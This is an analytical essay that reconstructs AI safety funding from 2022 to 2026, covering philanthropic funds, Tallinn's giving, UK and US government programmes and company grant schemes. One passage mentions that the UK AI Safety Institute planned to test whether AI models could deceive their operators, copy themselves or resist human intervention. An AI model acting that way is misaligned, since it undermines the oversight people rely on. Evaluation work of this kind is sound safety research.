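The $168 million figure was not published until September 2026, in Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It covers commitments to "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding". Subtracting the $50 million for technical research leaves $118 million for security and field-building. No one was clearly responsible for security until recently, so it can have been only a modest part of this. Most of the money must have gone to field-building, unless the $168 million figure uses a broader definition of technical work. Field-building on that scale is plausible, because in 2022 the database listed a little over $70 million for growing the effective altruism community with a focus on the long term, a category that included many of the courses, offices and fellowships through which people entered AI safety.

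The description of the $168 million does not mention policy, and an outside count for the following year suggests that the figure leaves it out. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a summer 2026 digest of funders, added up 226 public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds and reached about $400 million for 2025. Coefficient Giving's own figure for that year is $351 million. A count of public grants should be lower than an official total that includes unpublished ones, so the two funds must cover some work that the official figure excludes, and policy is the obvious candidate. This is a reasonable inference but not a certain one, because the bulletin's numbers are rounded and one of the two funds may also support work unrelated to AI.

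| Figure for 2024 | Source | What it counts | Policy grants | Unpublished grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $28 million | *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* | Non-policy grants under the AI heading, to about October | No | No |
| About $50 million | Berger | Commitments to technical research, full year | No | Probably |
| $63.6 million | *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* | AI safety grants in public data by January 2025 | Probably | No |
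| $168 million | Coefficient Giving | Commitments to technical safety, security and field-building | Apparently not | Probably |

### Why the official series starts in 2024

Coefficient Giving has not published figures for 2022 or 2023 that are comparable to the $168 million for 2024, so readers cannot tell from its figures when its AI funding passed the 2022 level. In the database, the non-policy AI grants of 2022 total about $61 million, or about $134 million if every grant for long-term community building is included, even those with little connection to AI. The comparable figure for 2022 is somewhere between these totals, plus whatever Open Philanthropy left unpublished. The $168 million for 2024 is above the top of this range, which suggests some growth, but unpublished grants could account for part of the difference.

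A cruder comparison covers the whole catastrophic-risk portfolio. Berger wrote that through 2022 about 30% of Open Philanthropy's funding had gone to causes then called longtermist. For 2022, 30% of the $650 million total is $195 million. For 2024, Coefficient Giving reports $168 million for AI and $30 million for biosecurity, or $198 million before any AI policy grants. The 30% is a figure for several years combined and may not fit 2022 exactly. Still, if policy grants added a few tens of millions, the portfolio had grown only modestly by the end of 2024 and was far short of the planned doubling.

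The doubling happened within 2025, when commitments to technical safety, security and field-building rose to $351 million. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving expected to exceed $1 billion for the year. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports a total of just over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, up more than 50% and the most in the organization's history.

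Some of the growth came from donors other than Good Ventures, who provided over $200 million of the 2025 total, more than twice as much as the year before. Berger did not say how much of it went to AI. He also reported that Good Ventures was eager to give faster, whereas a year earlier he had said it was an open question whether Good Ventures should spend much more quickly on AI risks.

Coefficient Giving says it accelerated because its staff had come to think that AI powerful enough to transform society might arrive within a few years, and because they expected a wave of new donors whose money organizations would need to be ready to use. Organizations take time to hire and plan, so the staff valued a dollar granted now more than a dollar granted in two years. These reasons have little to do with FTX. Coefficient Giving also changed its process, so that a typical grant now needs approval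 from only one person besides its investigator. A $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute took 12 days from the first conversation.

The 226 grants from 2025 in the *AI safety funder bulletin* average about $1.8 million, close to the earlier average of $1.67 million, so the increase that year came mainly from making more grants. In 2026 the grants became larger. Most of the catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has made since its founding date from that year. The largest for AI safety was $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization under Geoffrey Irving. The number of staff working on AI safety had also grown, to about 70 by the bulletin's estimate, but Coefficient Giving still named staff time as the main limit on what it could do.

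Some of the 2026 grants cover several years. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three. The two grants add about $138 million to 2026 commitments, but spread evenly they come to about $58 million a year.

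## Counting the other private donors

Private donors other than Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund committed about $15 million of the $119 million total for AI safety in 2022. In 2024 they gave at least $35 million. The increase, most of which came from Jaan Tallinn, replaced more than half of the $32 million that the Future Fund had promised. Several new funds opened in 2023 and 2024, but they either gave little to AI safety before 2025 or published figures that combine AI safety with other causes.

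### Tallinn's giving after FTX

In the count behind the $119 million baseline, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave AI safety about $7 million in 2022, $30 million in 2023 and $13.2 million in 2024. By these figures, Tallinn's giving quadrupled in the year after FTX failed, then fell by more than half. The fund's own lists support the rise but not the fall, because the count's 2024 figure leaves out about half of the money.

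The Survival and Flourishing Fund's running list of grants totals $18.2 million for 2022 across all causes. Groups that clearly work on AI, such as the Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research, account for $7.0 million of it. Including four organizations that do AI work among other things would raise the AI total to $10.4 million. One of them is Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs an online forum and offices that many AI safety researchers use. A broader count than the strict $7.0 million would make the later rise look smaller.

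Tallinn's giving more than doubled in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists about $20.5 million in grants for the first half of the year. The largest was $3.2 million for a team at the Alignment Research Center that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the research nonprofit FAR AI received $3.1 million in two grants. Some of the money went outside AI, including $1.2 million each to a group that plans how to feed people after a global disaster and to a prediction-market company. About $13 million to $15 million of the first-half money was for AI, as was perhaps $17 million of the $21.3 million granted in the second half, so the $30 million figure for 2023 looks right.

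In 2024 the fund held only one ordinary round. Tallinn provided all of its $19.86 million, well above the $5 million to $15 million he had planned, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). The $13.2 million figure counts two-thirds of that as AI safety, which is reasonable because a separate breakdown of a preliminary list by topic put AI at 71%.

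But Tallinn also gave through two other routes that year, which the $13.2 million excludes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $16.6 million from its Initiative Committee. At least $9.8 million of this was clearly for AI, including $4 million for Mila, a research institute in Quebec, and $2.3 million for the Center for AI Safety and its political arm. A further $4.1 million, $2.7 million of it from Tallinn and the rest from two other donors, went to work on "flexible hardware-enabled governors", mechanisms built into AI chips to enforce limits on their use. These grants bring the fund's AI total for 2024 to about $27 million, only a tenth below 2023.

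Tallinn's yearly reports also show no fall. He put his grants for all causes at $44 million in *jaan tallinn's 2023 philanthropy overview* (2024) and at $51 million in *jaan tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview* (2025). The fund's two rounds in 2023 account for about $40 million of the first total, but its ordinary round in 2024 accounts for less than $20 million of the second. Counting only the ordinary rounds would therefore leave out most of what he gave in 2024.

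Part of the growth came from rising cryptocurrency prices. In 2020 Tallinn pledged that each year for five years he would give away at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency. Because the formula used the lowest price, only a lasting rise increased what he owed. *jaan tallinn's 2021 philanthropy overview* gives his minimum for that year as $14.4 million. It was $23.8 million in 2023 and $42 million in 2024. He exceeded the minimum in all three years, and in 2023 he gave almost twice as much as he had to, so the pledge cannot fully explain the growth. When asked about his priorities after he published the 2023 figures, Tallinn wrote that the most urgent was to "slow down the extinction race". In his reports, he doesn't mention replacing FTX's money.

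The fund's recommendations rose again in 2025, to $34.3 million. But $9.7 million of that was in matching pledges, which recipients receive only if they raise money from other donors, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). That left $24.6 million unconditional. The list for 2026 has about $34 million from Tallinn and $29 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz's share is new to the fund, but he was already a donor to the field.

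### One gift under two names

Tallinn's money is easy to count twice because he gave it through more than one grantmaker. Lightspeed Grants, which Lightcone Infrastructure set up in 2022, made its first grants in 2023, with Tallinn as the largest donor. It planned to distribute $5 million but recommended $9.62 million after receiving about 600 applications.

At Tallinn's request, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) included those grants in its announcement for the second half of the year. Its total of $21.29 million therefore includes Lightspeed's $9.62 million. Counting the two separately would give $30.91 million, which is 45% too high.

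The error can also arise for a single recipient, such as FAR AI, which was to receive $472,577 through Lightspeed and $404,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, or $876,577 in all. Lightspeed split its grant into a first installment of $411,600 and a second of about $61,000. The fund's running list shows $464,000 for FAR AI, which is the fund's own grant plus Lightspeed's second installment. Relying on that list alone would miss the first installment, and adding Lightspeed's whole grant to it would count the second one twice.

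Lightspeed may also have added less than $9.62 million to Tallinn's total giving, because he might well have given more through the fund if Lightspeed had not existed. The fund had expected to distribute between $9 million and $21 million in that round, and it set its amounts after Lightspeed's to avoid overfunding applicants they shared. Excluding Lightspeed's grants, its recommendations came to $9.16 million, near the bottom of the expected range.

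The $21.29 million also includes about $1.5 million from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. That money counts toward the field's total but has to be excluded from any estimate of Tallinn's giving.

### The Long-Term Future Fund runs short

Unlike Tallinn, the Long-Term Future Fund gave less each year after FTX failed. It paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of $760,000 a month for all its causes (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). By spring 2023 it was spending about $1 million a month and receiving 90 applications a month, up from 69 in 2022. On 3 July it had $993,000 left, enough for about one more month.

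That September, one of the fund's managers estimated that it would be short by $450,000 a month for the next six months, or $2.7 million in total, according to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*. The shortage was partly a result of the fund's separation from Open Philanthropy, which stopped giving to it directly and offered to match other people's donations up to $3.5 million. The change was meant to make the fund more independent, but the fund had to look for new donors when many donors had less to give.

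It did not find enough of them to keep up its spending. Its grants for all causes came to $6.67 million in 2023, including about $4.3 million for AI safety. It planned to give $8.4 million in 2024 but gave $5.4 million, about $4 million of it for AI. In 2025 it gave roughly $3 million. The higher funding bar it adopted after the collapse would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier in 2022, so some of the decline came from choosing to protect quality with limited money.

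Much of the fund's money also came from donors already counted. In 2023 it received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy and about $760,000 from Tallinn through Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If it spent those gifts the same year, other donors paid for about $2.8 million of its grants, including less than $2 million of its AI grants.

### Funds that opened in 2023 and 2024

*Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* lists five grantmakers that started in 2023, three of which gave mainly to AI or to the long-term future: Lightspeed, Manifund's regranting program, and an AI safety fund at the Foresight Institute. The other two were a donors' circle for charities that support other charities, and the Nonlinear Network, which passes applications on to many funders. It projected that four of the five would commit between $8.5 million and $9.7 million that year.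 Lightspeed alone distributed about that much, so the other three of those four probably added little.

Austin Chen, who had worked on the prediction site Manifold Markets, founded Manifund in 2023. Manifund relies on regrantors, as the Future Fund did. Applications and grants are public, and money can arrive within days. Manifund gave about $1.5 million to AI safety in 2024. A 2026 tally of AI safety funders, based largely on public information and best guesses, lists Manifund at $6 million across 234 grants in 2025 and about the same for 2026. The average 2025 grant was therefore about $26,000, close to the Long-Term Future Fund's median, so Manifund took over some of the small grants that that fund could no longer afford.

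JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, started the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2023. It pools money from several donors and specializes in urgent needs. By 2026 it had raised $30 million over three years, which suggests about $10 million a year, but it hasn't published its annual spending. It makes some of its grants through Manifund, so the two funds' totals overlap.

The Navigation Fund started at about the same time with money from Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. Moore and Hoeijmakers (2025), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem (MCF 2025 memo)*, drew on a survey of grantmakers and charities connected with effective altruism. They describe the fund as moving $10 million to $100 million a year, though their ranking for 2024 places it between $10 million and $30 million. Both ranges cover all its causes. McCaleb had already given about $490,000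 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021, partly for AI work.

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, entered too late to affect the 2024 total. Its AI safety program made 27 grants worth $10 million in 2025 and may give $20 million in 2026. Whether these grants belong in the count depends on how AI safety funding is defined. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund wrote in late 2024 that the program explicitly did not fund research into catastrophic risks. Even if that is right, much of the work might still be useful for safety.

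### Advisers who grew, mostly for other causes

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs who promise to donate part of what they earn from their companies, grew faster than any other private group in these years. The money it moved to charities that specialist evaluators recommend rose from $25 million in 2022 to $80 million in 2023 and $140 million in 2024, according to Moore and Hoeijmakers. But these figures cover every cause, and Founders Pledge doesn't appear to have published an AI total. Counting the whole $115 million increase as AI safety funding would make it seem that the field had replaced the money lost in FTX's collapse several times over.

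Groups other than Open Philanthropy and GiveWell moved about $300 million in 2024. Moore and Hoeijmakers estimated that about 30% of this, or $90 million, went to global catastrophic risks. Because that figure covers pandemics and other dangers as well as AI, it is a rough upper limit on what these groups, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gave to AI safety.

The same groups grew further in 2025, but their funding for catastrophic risks apparently did not. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) revised their 2024 total to $340 million and put their 2025 total at $490 million. The share going to catastrophic risks fell from about 30% to 20%, so the amount was roughly $100 million in both years. It may still have grown, because the percentages are heavily rounded and two funders that give a lot to AI, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Macroscopic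 Ventures, did not share their 2025 figures.

Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019. Its AI grants focus on misuse, cooperation between advanced AI systems, and the possible welfare of AI systems. It also gives to animal welfare and to projects that support democracy. David Althaus, a co-founder, wrote in a comment on the 2025 memo that Macroscopic had planned to give around $30 million that year and might end up closer to $40 million. The 2026 tally lists $30 million as AI safety money, which is probably too high because Althaus's figure seems to cover all of Macroscopic's causes. Macroscopic planned to give $100 million in 2026.

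Longview Philanthropy, which advises very wealthy donors, became by far the largest private AI safety funder after Open Philanthropy. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* reported that Longview had moved more than $55 million between its founding in 2018 and October 2023, and expected to advise on more than $10 million in 2023. It directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice as much as in 2024, so its 2024 figure must have been under $30 million. The tally's projection for 2026 is about $350 million, based on a total on Longview's website that rose by $177 million in the first half of the year.

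Moore gives a much lower figure for Longview in 2025, about $30 million. The difference may be that Moore counts money donors pay into an organization's own accounts, while Longview's total also includes grants it recommended that clients paid directly to recipients. Longview's larger total is a better guide to its influence, but some of those grants may also appear in the records of its clients or other funds.

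| Funder | By the end of 2024 | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightspeed Grants | $9.6 million in 2023, mostly for AI | No grants listed | Lightcone plans $20 million through a new program |
| Manifund | $1.5 million for AI in 2024 | $6 million | $6 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Not published | About $10 million | Not published |
| Navigation Fund | $10–30 million for all causes in 2024 | Over $10 million for all causes | Not published |
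| Schmidt Sciences | No AI safety grants counted | $10 million | $20 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | Under $30 million in 2024 | Over $60 million | About $350 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Over $30 million for all causes in 2024 | $30–40 million, apparently for all causes | $100 million |
| Founders Pledge | $140 million for all causes in 2024 | $180 million for all causes | Not published |

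### The Future of Life Institute's $665 million

The largest gift to any AI safety organization in this period came in 2021, before FTX's charity opened, when Ethereum co-creator Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million at the time. The institute did not need to spend it that year, and selling so much of a thinly traded coin would have lowered its price. One 2023 estimate put the institute's spending from the gift at $30 million a year, assuming it could sell the coins for $300 million and spend the money over ten years.

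The institute paid out much less. Its AI safety grants in 2024 came to roughly $5 million, estimated from the programs it announced that year. They included a fellowship, named after Buterin, for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. The institute also gave about $1.5 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in late 2023 and $1 million for the AI chip projects. It spends money on its own campaigns too, so the grants understate its total contribution. Still, other organizations seem to have received less than 1% of the original gift in 2024, and adding the full $665 million to a yearly total would mix savings with spending.

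### How much was new

Traceable AI grants for 2024 total about $36 million. Of this, $27 million is on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's lists, and about $4 million came from the Future of Life Institute outside those lists. The Long-Term Future Fund's independent donors probably gave about $2 million, Manifund's donors $1.5 million, and various small donors $1 million. The 2023 total was about $32 million, nearly all of it from Tallinn. Private giving outside Open Philanthropy thus doubled from its 2022 level of $15 million in the first year after FTX failed, then grew slowly.

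The 2022 and 2024 totals both leave out Longview, Macroscopic and Founders Pledge, all of which were giving before FTX failed, so the comparison is reasonably fair. Counting Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund could raise the 2024 total by as much as $40 million, minus whatever they passed through the other funders, but nobody has published the figures needed to do the same for 2022.

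Most of the increase came from existing donors. Tallinn had supported AI safety for years, and the Future of Life Institute was spending a gift from 2021. In October 2023, a market on the forecasting site Manifold gave a 45% chance that a new donor would give at least $50 million to reducing existential risks or improving the long-term future before the end of 2024. None of the funds that opened in 2023 and 2024 is known to have given that much by then. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* also cites a broader forecast by Longview that AI safety would receive an extra $20 million to $100 million in donations in 2024, including money Longview did not advise on. The low end is plausible if Longview's own clients are included, but the high end would require tens of millions of dollars that do not appear in any public list.

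## Counting government and company money after ChatGPT

AI risk was regularly in the news after ChatGPT came out, but Berger observed in March 2024 that little philanthropic money had followed besides Open Philanthropy's. The larger new sums came from governments and AI companies, which offered about $46 million to outside researchers in 2023 and 2024. The British government also announced £100 million (about $127 million) for what became its own AI safety institute. Estimates of the recovery depend heavily on whether they include this British money, which nonprofits could not apply for.

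### From public attention to budgets

The British government reacted early to ChatGPT's release. On 24 April 2023, less than five months later, the prime minister and Michelle Donelan, who headed the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large, general-purpose systems like the one behind ChatGPT. Donelan called the release "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023).

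According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the taskforce would invest in infrastructure for foundation models and in buying AI for public services. The announcement promised safe and reliable models, but it discussed productivity, health care and British competitiveness more. At that point, the government did not intend the money mainly for preventing severe harm.

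The emphasis shifted toward safety over the next few months. In May the Center for AI Safety published a statement, signed by many leading researchers, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Ian Hogarth became chair of the taskforce in June. By September he described its job as building a research team to evaluate risks from the most advanced models, and the government had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November Britain hosted the first global AI Safety Summit and turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. DSIT kept the taskforce's other work of finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's AI industry.

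So the government had set aside the money before either the statement or the summit, but the share intended for safety changed afterwards.

Private donors had contributed to these developments. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $4 million in April 2023, the month before the statement. Berger also credited Open Philanthropy's grantees with contributing to the British summit and the US executive order on AI. He thought policymakers would have acted more slowly without the people his organization had supported since 2015. He was judging his own organization's work, but his claim is consistent with the taskforce's early recruits, who included researchers from Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, three organizations Open Philanthropy had funded.

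The government took longer to hire researchers than to announce a budget. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that when Hogarth arrived, DSIT employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, who had paused a doctorate to join. Hogarth measured progress by the team's combined years of such experience, which rose from three to more than 50 in 11 weeks. Hogarth (2023) gave the total as 150 years by the end of October. The AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) listed a technical team of more than 30 people in May 2024.

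Berger saw less political appetite for AI safety policy in 2024 than in 2023. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to assess risks before releasing a model, the US Senate's AI forums led to no meaningful legislation, and an organized lobby against safety regulation appeared. Government money had been slow to reach researchers, but it did not disappear as soon as political interest faded, and the British institute kept its funding.

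### The British institute and its grants

The £100 million was start-up funding, and the government did not publish a simple yearly split. In November 2023 DSIT promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year until 2030, provided the institute could show it still needed that much. DSIT later planned £66 million for the institute in 2025–26 (DSIT, 2025). If that matched the 2024–25 budget, about £34 million of the original sum was left for 2023–24. An even split would instead give £50 million a year. The institute therefore probably had between $64 million and $84 million to spend in 2024, at $1.27 to the pound. This understates its resources, because it also had priority access to publicly funded supercomputers.

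DSIT reported the summit's cost separately. Its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request gives the cost as £27.7 million, more than three times what the institute later offered in its first grants program.

Some of the institute's budget may have reached nonprofits through contracts. In September 2023 the taskforce announced partnerships with Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals (the model-testing team at the Alignment Research Center). By the end of October it had 11 partner organizations. It disclosed no amounts, and some partners may have received access or influence rather than money.

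Open grants came much later. At a second summit, in Seoul on 22 May 2024, Donelan announced up to £8.5 million for "systemic AI safety", which concerns how institutions and infrastructure can cope with AI. The first call opened almost five months later. It offered £4 million for about 20 projects, up to £200,000 each, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. Applications closed on 26 November and the institute planned to award the first grants in February 2025, so none of this money belongs in a count of payments for 2024. The planned award date was 22 months after the government announced the taskforce and 26 months after ChatGPT came out.

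According to the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* (2024), applicants had to be in Britain and attached to an organization that could receive the money, such as a university, business or charity. Independent researchers without a host could not apply. Much of the work also fell outside McAleese's definition of AI safety. For example, the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds* suggests projects on stopping the spread of fake images on online platforms.

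In March 2025, the AI Security Institute opened a £5 million Challenge Fund to researchers and nonprofits worldwide, giving priority to work that would not happen without its support, according to DSIT (2025). The institute, which took its current name in February 2025, now reports more than £15 million in grant funding.

### Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky research that might lead to breakthroughs, started a larger program called Safeguarded AI. It has £59 million over four years, or about $19 million a year if spread evenly. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a plan to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI systems within agreed limits when they did a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid. Researchers would give the gatekeeper a scientific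 model of the relevant part of the world and use mathematical proofs to check that the other systems stayed within those limits.

The first call for proposals, on the underlying mathematics, ran from 11 April to 28 May 2024. ARIA offered up to £3.5 million for the first year and expected to make 10 to 16 awards, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* (2024). Individuals and teams could apply, and ARIA (2024) promised decisions on 10 July. The next call sought teams to use the gatekeeper in industries where mistakes are dangerous. ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million for ten teams, to start in November or December 2024, and welcomed nonprofits and companies of any size.

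The two calls offered up to £8.9 million (about $11 million), and recipients could have received only part of it by the end of 2024. Some of the later recipients were presumably energy or health companies that had never depended on AI safety donors.

ARIA never made the largest planned award, £18 million to a single nonprofit to develop the machine learning. This was almost a third of the program's budget. ARIA paid for a first phase, in which up to five teams spent three and a half months writing full proposals, and then canceled this part of the program. Its *Safeguarded AI* page calls the change a "strategic pivot". ARIA is now looking for teams to build security software whose key properties are proved by computer. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025—26* (2026) presents the changes as strengthening the program's technical foundations. The agency's founders wanted it to drop plans that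 no longer looked promising, so the cancellation is not evidence of failure, but it is a good reason not to count the £59 million as money the field had received.

### American and company grants

The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research, half in 2023 and half in 2024. American universities and nonprofits could apply. The program covered research on making AI systems withstand unusual or hostile inputs, detecting unexpected behavior, and working out what is happening inside a model. University grants often run for several years, so recipients probably received some of the money after 2024.

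Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the $20 million, and the government supplied the other $15 million, or $7.5 million a year if Open Philanthropy's share was spread evenly. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* includes the full $10 million for 2023 in its estimate of academic funding, so adding that estimate to Open Philanthropy's grants could count part of the money twice.

Much larger research programs mention AI safety without being mainly about it. In 2022 the British government's research funder announced £117 million for training doctoral students in AI, with priorities that included "responsible and trustworthy AI" alongside health, farming and defense. Counting all of it would add about $150 million to the total, though the program was announced before FTX failed and will mostly train people for other work.

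AI companies announced two grant programs late in 2023. On 25 October the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a $10 million AI Safety Fund. It was mainly for new ways of testing models, including "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave. On 14 December OpenAI announced $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants for academic labs, graduate students, nonprofits and individual researchers. One of its topics was "weak-to-strong generalization", or whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Neither program had time to pay out much before the end of the year.

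OpenAI's program came closest to replacing what the Future Fund had offered, because students and independent researchers could apply directly. But it funded only technical work, and it began more than a year after the Future Fund closed. Korbinian Kettnaker, the Cambridge student who lost his $158,000 grant, had left his doctorate ten months before the program began.

| Program | Announced or opened | Amount | Period | Who could apply | When money could reach recipients |
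|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK taskforce, later AI Safety Institute | April 2023 | £100 million | Probably to March 2025 | No open applications | Institute's own spending from 2023 |
| AI Safety Institute's systemic safety grants | May 2024 | £8.5 million, with £4 million in the first phase | 12 months for the first grants | Researchers with a UK host organization | From February 2025 |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | April 2024 | £59 million | Four years | Individuals, companies and nonprofits | From the second half of 2024 |
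| National Science Foundation program | For 2023 and 2024 | $20 million, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy | Two years of awards | US universities and nonprofits | From 2023, probably continuing after 2024 |
| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | October 2023 | $10 million | Not specified | Researchers working on model testing | Probably from 2024 |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | December 2023 | $10 million | Not specified | Academic labs, students, nonprofits and individuals | Probably from 2024 |

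### What companies spend on their own safety teams

McAleese estimated in 2023 that four companies were contributing about $32 million a year to AI safety through their own staff, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He was asking what it would cost to run the same teams as nonprofits, which may differ from what the companies actually spent. His formula is

annual cost = number of safety staff × average salary × 2.

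The multiplier of two covers benefits, office space, computing and other costs. He chose it as a compromise between MIRI's ratio of 1.6 and Redwood Research's 3.3.

| Company | Safety staff | Cost per person | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 5–20 | $400,000 | $1.6–15 million |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $600,000 | $2.9–20 million |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $600,000 | $6.2–32 million |
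| Conjecture | 5–15 | $300,000 | $1.2–5.5 million |

Conjecture was a small London company founded in 2022. The midpoints of the staff ranges give a total of 60 people and a cost of about $30 million, close to McAleese's result. The cost for Anthropic looks slightly low, since twice McAleese's salary estimate of $360,000 is $720,000. Correcting that adds $3 million, which hardly matters when the size of each team is uncertain by a factor of three or four.

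The multiplier used to convert salaries into total costs affects the estimate more. Sixty people at McAleese's salaries would earn about $17 million. At Redwood's ratio of 3.3, they would cost about $55 million, slightly above the top of his range. Redwood's ratio may be the better guide for companies with large computing budgets, and McAleese thought his estimate was probably too low because of those budgets.

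The estimate also went out of date quickly because it depends on staff numbers. McAleese took each company's size from LinkedIn, which listed 164 people at Anthropic. At $600,000 each, another 50 safety researchers at one company would cost $30 million, almost as much as his total for all four companies. When he updated his survey in January 2025, he added grants for 2024 but appears to have left the company estimate unchanged, so a reader could easily mistake it for a 2024 figure.

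The $32 million should be included in a comparison with 2022 only if the 2022 figure also covers company teams. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all had safety researchers before FTX failed, so counting them only in the later years would make existing jobs look like new funding. If spending on these teams had doubled since 2022, for example, only $16 million of the $32 million would be new.

### With and without the British institute

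McAleese mentions the £100 million taskforce but leaves it out of his summary of other funding sources. That is the right choice for judging whether nonprofits recovered, because a group that lost a Future Fund grant in November 2022 could not pay its staff from the institute's budget. It might even have lost people to the institute, which was hiring from the same small field. DSIT also said the institute would focus on research that universities and companies were not doing, so it was not designed to replace their work.

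Some philanthropic money went toward the institute's work. Open Philanthropy funded Arcadia Impact, a nonprofit whose software engineers designed tests for the institute and helped build the platform for running them.

The institute arguably belongs in the count because it did work the field had long wanted. It planned to test whether AI models could deceive the people operating them, copy themselves or resist human attempts to intervene. A researcher doing those tests for the government contributes as much to AI safety as one doing them for a nonprofit. But the institute also studied bias, privacy and effects on democracy, which McAleese's definition excludes. It published no breakdown by subject, so anyone who includes it has to guess what share qualifies.

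Counting the taskforce's money changes the total by more than all the outside grants combined. The National Science Foundation program was worth $15 million over the two years, excluding Open Philanthropy's contribution. The two company programs offered $20 million and the first two Safeguarded AI calls about $11 million, bringing the total for all three sources to $46 million. Adding the taskforce's full £100 million raises it to $173 million, assuming the government spent the start-up money by March 2025. Both totals exclude the new American and Japanese safety institutes and the companies' own teams.

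The yearly totals also depend on which year the company programs are counted in. Outside grants come to $27.5 million in 2023 and about $19 million in 2024 if counted by announcement date. But the companies announced their $20 million so late in 2023 that most of it must have reached researchers after the year ended. Moving it to 2024 gives $7.5 million for 2023 and $39 million for 2024. Including the institute's budget raises the 2024 figure to between $103 million and $123 million.

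## Adding up the totals and dating the recovery

Philanthropic funding for AI safety probably regained its 2022 level in 2025. Published grants totaled about $78 million for 2023 and $99 million for 2024, compared with the $119 million that donors committed in 2022. Adding grants from governments and companies brings the 2024 total roughly level with 2022, and adding the British institute's budget brings it well above. Counting both field-building and the grants that Open Philanthropy never published would probably put the recovery in 2024.

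### McAleese's totals

In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese used a program to add up each year's AI safety grants from the databases of Open Philanthropy and the other main funds. He left out smaller funds, most individual gifts, academic grants and companies' own spending, so he thought his totals were probably too low. The totals had been rising by about $13 million a year on average. On that trend, funding would have grown from $119 million in 2022 to about $145 million in 2024.

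AI safety funding shrank in 2023. McAleese gives $46 million for Open Philanthropy, $30 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4.3 million for the Long-Term Future Fund, or about $80 million together. That is a third less than his total for 2022, and nearly all of the fall came from the loss of FTX's money. The 2023 total is only about 7% less than donors other than the Future Fund committed in 2022.

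In January 2025 he posted a total of $111.2 million for 2024, close to his total for 2022. But the 2024 figure includes $22.9 million from the National Science Foundation and the two company grant programs, and his 2022 total contains no money of that kind. Without it, the 2024 total is $88.3 million, almost exactly what donors other than the Future Fund gave in 2022. By this count, other donors had replaced almost none of the Future Fund's $32 million after two years.

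A reader of the survey had earlier projected $189 million for 2024. The reader first gave the total as $169 million, but another reader corrected the addition. Of the $78 million difference from McAleese's result, $50 million arises because the reader included the British taskforce and the companies' own safety teams. Another $25 million comes from the Future of Life Institute, though the reader suspected that it would give far less than projected. The projection for Open Philanthropy, extrapolated from earlier years, was $16 million too high.

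| Source of money for 2024 | Reader's projection | McAleese's count | After corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $80 million | $63.6 million | $63.6 million |
| Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20 million | $13.2 million | $27 million |
| Future of Life Institute | $30 million | $5 million | $4 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $2 million | $4 million | $2 million |
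| Manifund | Not listed | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Small donors | $2 million | $1 million | $1 million |
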